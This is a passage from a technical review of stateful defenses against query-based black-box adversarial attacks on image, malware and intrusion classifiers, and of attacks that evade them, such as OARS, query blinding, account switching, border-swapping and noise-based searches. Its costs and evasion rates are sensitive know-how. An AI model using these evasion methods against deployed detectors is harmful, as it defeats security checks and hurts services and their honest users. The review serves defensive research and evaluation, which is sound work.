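Detectors for text have similar problems. At the false positive rate of 0.49% that Li and colleagues reported on film reviews, a detector would raise 4,900 false alarms in a million messages. An email service also handles newsletters that go to thousands of people with only the name changed. Unless the detector treats these as a special case, it could flag nearly every copy after the first.

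Malware detectors often describe a program by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a particular system function or contacts a particular network address. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) used between 10,000 and about 59,000 features and measured the distance between two programs by counting the features on which they differ.

A developer who fixes a small bug may change only a few of these features, so successive versions of a legitimate program can look like consecutive attack queries. Rashid and Such score a program's similarity by comparing its distance to the nearest stored program with the average distance between two programs. If two programs differ in 100 features on average, a new version that changes five features scores 0.95, where 1 is an exact copy.

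Attackers can change malware a lot between queries without breaking it, for instance by copying many features from harmless programs into code that never runs. Their queries may therefore be further apart than two versions of an honest developer's program. If so, no distance threshold can catch the attack without also flagging the developer.

Rashid and Such tested three earlier kinds of detector (a plain distance check, PRADA, and a version of Chen and colleagues' design) on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. Attackers who knew the classifier's training data evaded them at average rates of 19 to 71%, depending on the detector and the collection. PRADA had the lowest evasion rate, 19% on Windows programs, but it also had a high false positive rate on nearly every collection. The plain distance check had a low false positive rate but stopped few attacks. The false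 positive rates count every harmless program labeled as malware, whether the detector or the classifier made the mistake.

Their own detector, MalProtect, combines distance with other signs of an attack. It checks how many features a program has, how many of them it shares with an earlier query, and how well an autoencoder can reconstruct it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, which it does poorly when the input is unlike its training data. In these tests, the autoencoder influenced MalProtect's decisions most, and distance mattered less.

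The better of MalProtect's two versions cut the highest average evasion rates from 84–94% to 5–13%, with a false positive rate close to that of the classifier alone. However, Rashid and Such filled the query store with randomly chosen programs, so their results do not show how often MalProtect would flag a developer who submits successive versions of the same program.

An intrusion detector classifies network flows, which are records of connections between computers. Ordinary flows can be very repetitive. A phone that checks for new mail every few minutes creates almost the same record each time, and thousands of phones downloading the same update create nearly identical records.

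*Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) adapted the similarity encoder to network flows and suggested banning the IP address behind suspicious queries, immediately or after a delay. Everyone in an office may share one address, so a single false alarm could cut off many people.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, describe other ways network flows differ from images. A flow combines numbers, such as its duration, with categories, such as its protocol. Many of these features depend on each other, so changing one can make another implausible or break the connection. This limits what an attacker can alter, but it also means that a distance designed for pixels cannot be applied directly to flows. In reviewing earlier defenses, they note that one system for rejecting suspicious flows can misjudge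 harmless traffic, and that people must adjust its thresholds by hand when traffic patterns change.

Their own defense responds to suspicious activity without blocking anything. It keeps a profile of normal traffic, including how long flows last and how many bytes they carry per second, and watches for sudden changes in response time or processor use, which may mean that someone is probing the system. When it detects such a change, it adds random noise to the features that deviate most from the profile, with more noise for larger deviations. It also adds a small amount of noise to traffic that looks normal. The intrusion detector then classifies the altered record, so a false alarm harms an ordinary user only if the noise changes the classification.

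## How have attackers adapted to stateful detection?

A detector that is too sensitive will flag ordinary users, so services have to leave attackers some room to evade it by making their queries less similar to one another. But less similar queries usually reveal less about the classifier, so attackers have looked for ways to escape detection without losing too much information.

### Disguised queries

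When Chen and colleagues proposed their detector, they also devised an attack on it, which they named query blinding. The attacker sends only altered copies of the image of interest, such as rotated, shifted or brightened ones, and uses the answers to estimate the classifier's answer for the original. An accurate classifier should still label a slightly brightened picture of a dog as a dog, but the detector may no longer match the query to earlier ones.

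Learning that the picture shows a dog doesn't help the attacker, who already knows that. To estimate a direction, the attacker has to compare the answers for two images that differ very slightly. If both images get the same alteration, they remain near-copies and the detector can still match them. If they get different random alterations, any difference between the answers comes mostly from the alterations. Blinding therefore has much the same effect as a randomized defense, except that the attacker adds the noise. Larger alterations hide the queries better but add more noise.

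Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the label-only version of NES, which they also changed to make fewer queries per estimate. The table shows some of the results. The last column is for a simpler detector that compares pixels directly instead of using the similarity encoder.

| Alteration | Attack success rate | Average queries | Average detections | Detections, comparing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
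| Rotation, small | 7% | 10,200 | 198 | 199 |
| Contrast, small | 23% | 11,200 | 219 | 219 |
| Brightness, small | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| Contrast, large | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| Brightness, large | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| Learned by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

Every ordinary alteration that worked at all led to more than 100 detections on average. These attacks set off the detector at about its maximum rate of one detection per 51 queries. The unmodified attack had set it off 6,377 times, so the attackers did save accounts, but only by sending fewer queries, not by disguising them. The test favored the encoder, because Chen and colleagues had trained it to ignore the same kinds of alteration.

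The learned alteration was more effective. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to redraw images so that the pixels changed a lot but a stand-in classifier still gave the same answer. This attack triggered only 37% of the maximum possible detections. The attacker's 97 accounts would cost $485 at $5 each, compared with about $20 in query fees.

Blinding worked poorly with Boundary Attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 2% when blinding altered the images' brightness. Boundary Attack adjusts its step size according to how often recent steps succeeded, and the imprecise answers made it shrink its steps until it stopped making progress.

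Blacklight also withstood most blinding. In the 2020 version of their paper, Li and colleagues added noise to the queries or shifted, rotated and zoomed them. Noise of about an eighth of a brightness level cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 95% to 20%, and Blacklight detected every successful run at every noise level. They also widened the probes, by more than a thousandfold for NES and up to a millionfold for HopSkipJump. NES's success rate fell to 0% and HopSkipJump's to 15%, and Blacklight still detected all of the attacks.

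In later tests by Feng and colleagues, five of six blinded attacks succeeded on at most 1% of images against Blacklight. The sixth, Square Attack, succeeded on 33% of CIFAR-10 images and 25% of ImageNet images. Those successes took two queries on average, so the detector had almost nothing to compare. *Query Provenance Analysis* also found that Blacklight and PIHA held up well against blinding, except when the underlying attack was Boundary Attack.

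Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows everything about Blacklight except its secret random numbers. For each query, this attacker makes the smallest pixel changes that keep its fingerprint from matching earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the changes exceeded the limit after 23 queries if no two fingerprints could share a hash, and after 533 if they could share as many as Blacklight tolerates. They judged this attack impractical because the two fastest attacks in their tests typically needed 760 and 957 queries. An attack that needs fewer than 500 queries would stay within the limit in the second case.

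### Learning from rejections

Chen and colleagues had considered whether attackers could learn how the detector works by watching which queries get an account banned. They calculated that an attacker learns at most about 5.6 bits from each ban, and concluded that reconstructing the encoder would take thousands of accounts. But an attacker only needs to know how far apart queries must be to avoid detection, and can learn that from a short series of tests.

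Feng and colleagues used this idea to build an attack strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The "oracle" is the detector, because the attacker learns from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. The attacker sends small groups of queries at different spacings and uses bisection to find the smallest spacing at which the service accepts nearly all of them. The attacker then runs an existing attack with queries at about that spacing and replaces any that the service still rejects.

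The strategy applies to all three operations that make up query attacks. The attacker uses wider probes to estimate a direction, takes longer steps, and stops each boundary search before successive points get too close. In Square Attack, which has no probes, the attacker recolors several squares at once. Blinding uses alterations chosen in advance, which may be too small to escape detection or so large that the answers become useless. OARS instead looks for the smallest change that escapes detection. It works the same way against any detector, assuming only that rejections become rarer as the spacing between queries grows.

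Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and tested them against Blacklight, PIHA, IIoT-SDA and the detector by Chen and colleagues. The attacks were NES, Square Attack, HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack, QEBA and SurFree. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller set of patterns, and SurFree searches for the boundary in random directions without estimating a gradient. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a particular wrong class. Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries per image and change pixel values by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. For attacks that use ℓ2 distance, this limit applied to the typical change rather than the largest. The detectors stayed active throughout, and the query counts include the queries used to find the right spacing.

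In their standard form, all six attacks failed against Blacklight on every image. Feng and colleagues stopped each of these attacks at the first rejection. The table shows the results with OARS, with query counts averaged over successful runs.

| Attack | Answer it needs | Success, CIFAR-10 | Queries | Success, ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
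| Square Attack | Scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| QEBA | Label | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

HopSkipJump, QEBA and Boundary Attack are the three weakest attacks on ImageNet, and they depend most on staying near the decision boundary. HopSkipJump and QEBA get information from labels only if their probes fall on both sides of the boundary, so they work less well when the detector forces them to end their boundary search early. Boundary Attack needs small steps to finish. NES can measure a slope from scores without first finding the boundary, and Square Attack and SurFree don't estimate directions at all.

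SurFree hardly needed the adjusted spacing. When Feng and colleagues kept its usual spacing and only replaced rejected queries, it succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 images and 71% of ImageNet images. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA still failed every time under those conditions.

At $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries in successful runs cost little on average. NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, so Blacklight added around 640, which cost less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. Half of the HopSkipJump runs on ImageNet failed, however, and if each failed run used its full 100,000 queries, the attacker would need about 128,000 queries per success, or around $190. An attacker who could see scores would do better with NES, which always succeeded and cost about $16 per image. One who saw only labels but would accept any wrong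 class could use SurFree for about $1.50.

The other rejecting detectors did no better. With OARS, the best attack on PIHA succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 100% of ImageNet images. Against IIoT-SDA, the malware detector, five of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time, with averages of 455 to 3,924 queries. Even the standard version of SurFree evaded it 91% of the time. The IIoT-SDA rates count altered grids of bytes that the classifier mislabels, but real malware also has to keep working.

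### Spreading an attack over several accounts

Chen and colleagues' detector bans accounts, so an attacker who uses OARS may lose accounts while looking for the right spacing. Feng and colleagues found it cheaper to run the standard attacks and switch to a new account after each ban. The attacker first submits the same image from a second account to see whether the detector recognizes it. If it doesn't, the service keeps separate records for each account and switching will work.

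The table compares these attacks on CIFAR-10 with the OARS attacks on Blacklight. Since bans only force the attacker to change accounts, the first query count is also roughly the number of queries each attack needs without a defense. The multipliers exclude the initial check, which takes about 50 queries.

| Attack | Queries, account-banning detector | Accounts | Queries, OARS against Blacklight | Rough multiplier |
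|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEBA | 948 | 19 | 1,294 | 1.4 |
| SurFree | 146 | 3 | 145 | 1.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,063 | 21 | 1,615 | 1.6 |
| NES | 861 | 18 | 1,540 | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 680 | 14 | 3,302 | 5 |
| Square Attack | 67 | 2 | 218 | 13 |

The standard attacks succeeded on at least 98% of images. Chen and colleagues had expected attackers to need about 100 accounts or more. The detector still limited each account to roughly 50 similar queries, as designed, but the attacks now used fewer queries, and several had easier goals. Boundary Attack, for example, no longer had to make the classifier predict a particular class.

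The account-banning detector offers little protection if accounts cost almost nothing, as Feng and colleagues assume. But at $5 each, the accounts would cost a HopSkipJump attacker $105, while the OARS attack on Blacklight costs about $2.40 in query fees. Even at 10 cents per account, the accounts and query fees would together cost about $3.70. It is therefore a stronger defense than Blacklight where accounts are hard to get, although its false alarms do more harm to honest users.

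### Changing the detector

Feng and colleagues tried several ways to strengthen Blacklight against OARS. They raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which caused many more false alarms, but all six attacks still succeeded on over 63% of CIFAR-10 images. The attacks automatically spaced their queries further apart. The researchers also changed the window length and the coarseness of the rounding while holding the false positive rate at 0.2%, and every attack still had a success rate of at least 80%.

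Replacing Blacklight's fingerprints with an established perceptual hash did not help either. NES with OARS succeeded on 99% of images against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ.

A service can also run two detectors and reject a query if either one flags it. Against Blacklight and PIHA together, success rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63% for SurFree to 95% for Square Attack, only slightly lower than the 67% to 99% range against PIHA alone. The attacker can adjust the spacing in response to rejections without knowing which detector caused them.

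All these changes leave the rejections visible. The service could instead give flagged queries a random label or noisy scores, so the attacker can't easily detect collisions. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but they expect an attacker could recognize random replies from their distribution. They also point out that sending the same image twice might produce a random wrong label, giving the attacker a misclassification without any change to the image.

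A content filter could avoid that problem by answering "blocked" to every flagged query. But an attacker could still reveal the detector by sending near-copies of a harmless picture and noticing when the filter starts to block them. Honest users would also be worse off than with an open rejection, because they would get a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong.

OARS is harder to apply to text. On film reviews, Blacklight reduced the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, from 100% to 0%. Feng and colleagues made the queries less alike by inserting and removing spaces and words, which raised the success rate to 78%. However, the successful attacks changed 20% of the words on average, which many readers would notice.

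### Do the results hold up?

Two later groups also tested OARS against Blacklight. *AdvQDet* used the same six base attacks and found success rates of 37 to 100% against Blacklight and PIHA, consistent with the original results.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports results much less favorable to the attacker. Lee and colleagues tested OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack on 20 images from each dataset, with up to 50,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, neither attack ever succeeded, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of images, compared with 50% and 38% in the original tests, but with so few images these differences could easily be due to chance.

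The CIFAR-10 results differ too much for chance to explain, so the two groups' attacks were probably not equivalent. Lee and colleagues write that HopSkipJump needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries without a defense, about 20 times as many as Feng and colleagues' version used on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues' attacks may have been less efficient, or may have had to find smaller changes. A detector that forces queries apart does more to stop an attacker who needs a small change than one who can accept a large one.

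### Attacks that start with noise

More recent attacks avoid near-copies from the start, so they need few or no rejections to guide them. Lee and colleagues designed one specifically against Blacklight that alters a sparse pattern of pixels in each query, spread out so that almost every window contains at least one. The fingerprints then no longer match, although most of the image is unchanged. Combined with Boundary Attack, this method produced an adversarial example without setting off Blacklight, but Lee and colleagues give no success rate.

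DPAttack, a 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, uses only the classifier's labels and adds random noise to each change it tries. They tested it against Blacklight on an ImageNet classifier, with a limit of 100 queries, and counted any detected run as a failure.

| Version of DPAttack | Attack success rate | Runs detected | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 22–25% | 77–78% | 11–17 |
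| With noise | 41–43% | 0% | 39–40 |

The ranges cover two versions of the attack. Without noise, nearly every run either succeeded quickly or got caught. With noise, Blacklight detected none of the runs, but the limit of 100 queries still protected more than half of the images. A successful attack cost about six cents.

The noise probably harms DPAttack less than it harms NES or HopSkipJump, because those attacks compare near-copies of an image, while DPAttack makes large changes to whole groups of pixels and checks whether the label changes. A little noise rarely hides the effect of changes that large.

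Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, go further and base the search on noise. Their attacker looks for a central image whose noisy copies often fool the classifier, rather than for one particular adversarial example. To test a possible center, the attacker sends a batch of copies with independent noise and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. A standard statistical formula converts this count into a lower bound on the chance that a new copy will fool the classifier. The attacker then moves the center closer to the original image while keeping the bound above a chosen level.

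"Certifiable" here means that before sending a particular copy, the attacker has a guaranteed minimum chance of success, at a stated level of confidence. The default minimum was only 10%, so an attacker might need several tries, but the attacker can set it higher.

The noise also keeps Blacklight from detecting the search. The noise typically changes each pixel value by several brightness levels, more than enough to prevent a match. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Blacklight detected none of the queries. One version of the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4% with an average of 148 queries per image, but it used a separate neural network to choose its starting point. A version without that network cut accuracy to zero with 603 queries.

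The changes were large, however, with average ℓ2 lengths of 13.7 and 33.1, or about 9 and 22 brightness levels per pixel value. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack matched the second version's success and detection rates with smaller changes and far fewer queries.

Combining Blacklight with a randomized defense may not stop this kind of attack either. When the service added noise to every input, the average success rate of the older attacks on ImageNet fell from 69% to 25%, but Hong and colleagues' attack still succeeded on about 99% of images. Their attacker already treats each answer as random and estimates the share of wrong answers, so the attack can also handle the noise that the service adds.

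### Filling the query store

An attacker can also send near-copies without triggering a match if the detector no longer stores the earlier ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* tested this on a version of Blacklight that kept only recent queries. The attackers sent harmless queries between rounds of the attack to push their earlier queries out of the store. With more than 35 rounds of harmless queries in between, almost every attack succeeded.

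The attacker has to guess how many queries the detector stores and pay for enough harmless queries to push an earlier one out. A larger store makes this much more expensive. If it holds the last million queries and nobody else is using the service, pushing out one query costs $1,500 at $1.50 per thousand. On a busy service, other customers' queries also push out old ones, so the attacker has to buy fewer.

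### How the cost compares with the theory

The query-complexity bounds for undefended classifiers don't cover stateful detection, but they suggest why it often adds so few queries to an attack. If the blocked class is convex, an attacker can find a near-optimal input by checking the corners of a diamond-shaped region. The corners are far apart, so a detector would not normally flag them as near-copies. It would interfere only when the attacker bisects along a line and the test points get too close together. If the detector forces points to stay a distance r apart, the attacker can still find an input whose distance from the original is within about r of the minimum, so the detector limits the attacker's precision without forcing more queries.

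This is only a rough guide for an image classifier, because neither class is generally convex, but it fits the results. Lee and colleagues found that HopSkipJump needed random changes averaging about three brightness levels to escape Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues allowed changes of about 13 levels, so their attackers could lose three levels of precision and often still succeed. If they had allowed only four levels, the same detector might have stopped many more attacks.

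Attacks that estimate directions have an additional problem because, as Hooda and colleagues found, wider probes give worse estimates. No theorem gives the number of extra queries needed, and the measured increase varies widely. On CIFAR-10, it was less than a factor of two for NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA. On ImageNet, the $18 that Blacklight added to a successful HopSkipJump attack implies a factor of two to three. Counting failed runs at their full budget raises that to roughly 8 to 13.

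These factors are far below what the first tests of Blacklight suggested. Li and colleagues' estimate of three years for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 assumed the attacker would keep sending the same closely spaced queries. With OARS, a successful attack took an average of 1,615 queries, which a service that accepts 1,800 queries a minute would answer in under a minute. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that defenders can measure a detector's protection only by testing it against attackers who adapt to it.

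## Have later detectors withstood adaptive attackers?

Most detectors published since OARS withstand it, but attacks designed against the newer detectors evade several of them. OARS beat Blacklight and PIHA because both check a query only against its closest match, so an attacker just has to learn how far apart queries must be to avoid a match. Later detectors analyze groups of queries, compare images in ways that are harder to fool, or don't reveal whether they have flagged a query.

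### Linking queries into a graph

The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA) links each new query to the most similar earlier one. It normally uses PIHA's hashes and weights each link by the share of hash values the two images have in common. To avoid linking unrelated images, the service first loads about 1,000 ordinary images, then links two images only if they are more alike than 90% of the pairs among those.

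Attacks form a recognizable pattern in this graph. To estimate a direction, the attacker sends copies of the current image, which surround it like spokes. The attacker then takes a step, and a new set of spokes forms around the next image. Ordinary queries are rarely linked to each other, and in one test 84% of them had no links.

QPA scores each connected group of queries by summing the weights of its links. An average would be easier to evade, because OARS makes each query less like the last. If OARS lowers the typical similarity to 0.3, a run of 500 queries still scores about 150, while three similar holiday photographs score at most 2. QPA then applies Grubbs's test, which measures how many standard deviations the largest score lies above the mean, and removes outliers one at a time until none remain.

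A picture that thousands of people upload would also get a high score. QPA therefore passes the outliers to a graph neural network, a classifier that takes the links and their weights as input. QPA then rejects queries from any group that the network classifies as an attack. Without the network, the false positive rate rose from almost zero to 5.3%.

On streams in which 1% of queries came from standard attacks, QPA detected 96% of the attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. Its average false positive rate was 0.04%. On frames from YouTube videos of faces, it flagged 0.23% of ordinary queries, while Blacklight flagged 32% and PIHA 24%. QPA took about 20 queries to make its first detection, while the other two took about five.

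With OARS, six attacks succeeded against QPA on an average of 4.1% of images across four datasets. In one run, the OARS version of NES got past Blacklight after 3,075 queries but failed against QPA after 614. No query in that run was similar enough to an earlier one to look suspicious by itself, but the group's score kept rising. The highest success rates were 20% for Square Attack and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. On some images these attacks need fewer than ten queries, which is too few for QPA to detect because it only examines groups of more than 15.

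The same paper reports twelve failure rates for Blacklight against OARS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all of which match those of Feng and colleagues to the percentage point. It probably reused them, so they are not independent confirmation. QPA's network trained on examples of the same six attacks it later faced, so its results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against unfamiliar attacks.

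QPA is fast because it keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. It took 1.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query and 14.5 per ImageNet query, less than Blacklight or PIHA on the same machine. The service erases the graph every 24 hours, so an attacker can stop at the first rejection and continue the next day. *Query Provenance Analysis* estimates that the attack would then take 333 days, based on an average attack of 6,721 queries and about 20 queries a day. By the same calculation, SurFree would take about eight days on CIFAR-10, and a DPAttack of median length (39 queries) would take two.

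### Looking for a trend in the scores

Lee and colleagues published a two-stage detector in 2026. One stage looks for similar queries and is deliberately strict. The other clears groups of queries that are similar but harmless, such as stills from a security camera.

The similarity stage resembles Blacklight, but it rounds more coarsely (in steps of 80 brightness levels instead of 50) and uses more secret randomness. Besides shifting the bin edges by a secret amount, it sometimes rounds a value up at random, so the same small change to an image may escape detection once and be caught the next time. An attacker who uses OARS to find the right spacing tends to settle on one that is too small. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, OARS chose random changes of up to 14.9 brightness levels without the random rounding and 13.7 with it, and they report that the smaller changes were not enough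 to escape. Against Blacklight, OARS chose changes of up to 6.5 levels.

Once a group contains at least 15 similar queries, the detector takes the class predicted for the first of them and lists the score that each query gave that class. In an attack these scores tend to drift, because each query depends on earlier answers. The detector measures this with the Ljung–Box test, whose standard form is

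Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed from k = 1 to h

where n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between scores that are k places apart, and h is the largest gap considered. If a value of Q this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time, the detector flags the group.

In the main test, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 photographs and 2,000 camera stills. The detector's true positive rate, averaged over five attacks, was 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lee and colleagues report a false positive rate of at most 0.06, but that is the average for ImageNet, and the rate for Boundary Attack alone was 0.09.

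As in their figures for Blacklight, the 0.06 rate is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, which depends on how common attacks are. If 6 of every 100 flagged queries are harmless and attacks become ten times rarer, about 39% of flagged queries will be harmless. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same rate as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags. On that reading, the rate would be 6%, far worse than Blacklight's usual 0.2%, although this test included many more near-copies.

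The camera stills were also an easy case, because Lee and colleagues shuffled them in the main test, which destroys any trend in their scores. Real footage can have trends, for instance when a car approaches or the light fades. In a smaller test they kept the stills in order, and the detector flagged none of 200 sequences, but footage from a camera that watches slower changes might cause false alarms.

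Their evidence on adaptive attackers is weaker. They ran OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack against the similarity stage alone, on 20 images from each dataset, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. Zero successes on 20 images is consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%. They also report that the two attacks need 20,000 to 35,000 queries without any defense, so the limit of 50,000 allowed for a slowdown of only about 1.4 to 2.5 times.

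Their OARS attacks had also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although those of Feng and colleagues had succeeded. An attack's failure against a new detector is little evidence that the detector is strong if the attack also fails against one known to be weak.

They also did not test an attacker who tries to evade the stage that detects trends. NES, for example, sends its probes in opposite pairs, so high and low scores tend to alternate. The order of the probes doesn't affect the direction estimate, so the attacker could shuffle them to remove that pattern, leaving only the slower drift from one step to the next.

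### Comparing angles or content

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore how far apart queries are and measure the angle between successive changes. If xᵢ is the latest query, the detector, GWAD, computes

cos(δᵢ₋₁, δᵢ), where δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁

HopSkipJump sends copies of one image with independent random noise u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The first two changes between successive queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, which contain u₂ with opposite signs. In an image with thousands of values, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular and equally long, so the cosine of the angle between successive changes is about −½. For NES, which sends each noise vector and its opposite, the cosine is about −0.71. OARS widens the probes, which lengthens the changes but doesn't alter these angles, so it doesn't hide them.

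GWAD collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram and uses a small neural network to classify whether it looks like an attack. On long runs of six standard attacks, it detected more than 99% of each. But the histogram takes 258 queries to fill, and many attacks finish sooner. The cosines are also meaningful only if the service knows which queries came from the same sender.

*AdvQDet* improves the comparison between images instead. It starts from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and adds 20 adjustable inputs called prompt tokens. Training adjusts these so that two altered copies of a picture get similar encodings. Some copies are cropped or recolored, and others contain changes computed to push the encodings apart. The detector stores the encodings of all users' queries together and flags a new query if its encoding is close enough to any stored one.

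AdvQDet can also return the answer it gave to the earlier image instead of rejecting the query. The attacker then learns nothing new about the classifier, and the reply doesn't openly reveal a collision.

In AdvQDet's own tests, seven standard attacks and six OARS attacks had a 0% success rate, and detection took about three queries on average. It also took at most five queries to catch attackers who knew the original CLIP encoder and others who knew the trained version in full. Each encoding takes two kilobytes, and comparing a query with a million stored ones took 8 milliseconds on a graphics card. The paper reports no measured false positive rate, so these results do not show how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary users' queries.

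### An independent re-test

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested QPA, AdvQDet and GWAD. They confirmed that OARS does badly against QPA and AdvQDet. On 200 ImageNet images, the OARS version of Square Attack never succeeded against AdvQDet, even after four restarts. Against QPA, it succeeded on 4% of images, or 7% with restarts.

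They then designed an attack called DazzlePatch. For each query, it replaces the border of the image with that of another picture and confines its adversarial changes to the middle. Each query looks like a new image to the detector, but the classifier's answers still show which changes to the middle help. At the end, the attacker restores the original border, so the finished image stays within the usual limit on changes. The table shows the share of images on which at least one run succeeded.

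| Largest change to a pixel value | AdvQDet | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (13 brightness levels) | 39% | 54.5% |
| 0.07 (18 levels) | 54% | 77% |
| 0.09 (23 levels) | 75.5% | 87.5% |

The rates are cumulative, so the lower rows include successes from earlier runs with smaller changes. QPA flagged fewer than 4% of DazzlePatch's queries, presumably because the new border changed so many hashes that QPA could no longer link the queries into a group to analyze. AdvQDet flagged 36 to 67%, depending mostly on how much of the original image remained, but the attack still succeeded on more than a third of the images.

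GWAD did worse. Ali and colleagues improved its detection by shortening its histogram from 256 cosines to 16 so that it could react sooner. Square Attack still succeeded on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.05. Most of those changes exceeded the stricter limit in Park and colleagues' tests, under which only 1.1% would count as successes. With changes of at most 0.01, however, 58.9% of the attacks succeeded within the stricter limit.

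The re-test also measured how often AdvQDet flags ordinary images. AdvQDet flagged 6% of pictures of lemons and 58% of pictures of great white sharks, with 50 pictures of each. Among Chinese traffic signs, it flagged none of 16 roundabout signs but 85% of the signs for a speed limit of 60. It flagged 97% of pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, in a comparison with pictures of non-cancerous conditions.

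Errors like that would be dangerous if the service returned stored answers, because a patient with cancer could get the answer for someone else's harmless mole. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining the prompt tokens on such images might help. But an encoder that matches disguised copies of a shark image will also tend to match images of different sharks, which is the same trade-off between detection and false alarms that limited Blacklight.

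Ali and colleagues report that randomly cropping and resizing the inputs cut attack success against the detectors by up to 26.5%. They did not test Lee and colleagues' detector. That detector compares small windows of two images and needs only a few matches on ImageNet, so swapping the border might not be enough to fool it.

### When both sides learn

Ali and colleagues invented a new trick for a fixed set of detectors. *The Adaptive Arms Race* instead automates the choice of an attack's settings. It uses reinforcement learning, which improves a program's choices through trial and reward, to adjust an existing attack while it runs. For HopSkipJump, the program sets the number and width of the probes and the length of each step. It can also learn when to disguise a query, for example by rotating it. It is rewarded for getting closer to the original image and needs only labels, not visible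 rejections.

The defender also learns. Its detector encodes each query and measures the distance to the last query it flagged as part of an attack. If the distance is below a radius that the defender keeps adjusting, the service returns the second most likely class instead of the most likely one.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for targeted attacks with up to 5,000 queries. An attack succeeds if it finds an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original image, or about 14 brightness levels per pixel value. BAGS is a random-search attack in which every query is a possible adversarial example.

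| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Learning | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| Standard | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning (attacker's best case) | 5% | 23% |

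Without any defense, BAGS looks harmless with its default settings but always succeeds with learned ones. Anyone who had tested Blacklight only with standard BAGS, or with its OARS version, would have concluded that Blacklight stopped the attack. OARS was at some disadvantage because the service never openly rejected a query, so the attack had to treat unhelpful labels as rejections.

The lower rows show how much the result depends on which side adapted last. A defender that learned against a fixed attacker stopped every attack, but an attacker that then learned against that fixed defender regained some of its success. A success rate of 0% may therefore mean only that the attacker has not yet adapted to the defense. When both sides learned at once, the attacker's best success rates ranged from 1% to 36% across both attacks, two datasets, and networks with and without adversarial training.

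The trained defense did not always work against attacks it had not been trained on. The OARS version of HopSkipJump succeeded on 50% of CIFAR-10 images against a defense trained on a different attacker, and on 5% after the defense was retrained against OARS.

These experiments used only small images, and half of all queries came from the attacker, a far larger share than most services would receive. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 0.5 percentage points. When the defense returns the second most likely class, an attacker may be able to get an unaltered image misclassified just by resubmitting it, a weakness Feng and colleagues also noted for random labels. This did not count as a successful attack in the tests, because the attacker needed a particular wrong class.

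### What a convincing test would include

A test of a new detector should first show that the attack succeeds against an undefended classifier and comes close to its published results against Blacklight. Lee and colleagues' OARS attacks did not come close to those published results, which would have been a reason to check the attacks for faults before using them on the new detector.

The attacker should then target whatever the new detector relies on. Against QPA, the attacker should keep queries from being linked; against GWAD, finish before the histogram fills; and against Lee and colleagues' detector, break the trend in the scores. Running OARS is not enough, because it targets the distance between single queries, and these detectors no longer rely on that distance alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defenses for language models, where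 stronger attacks broke defenses that had originally reported near-zero attack success rates.

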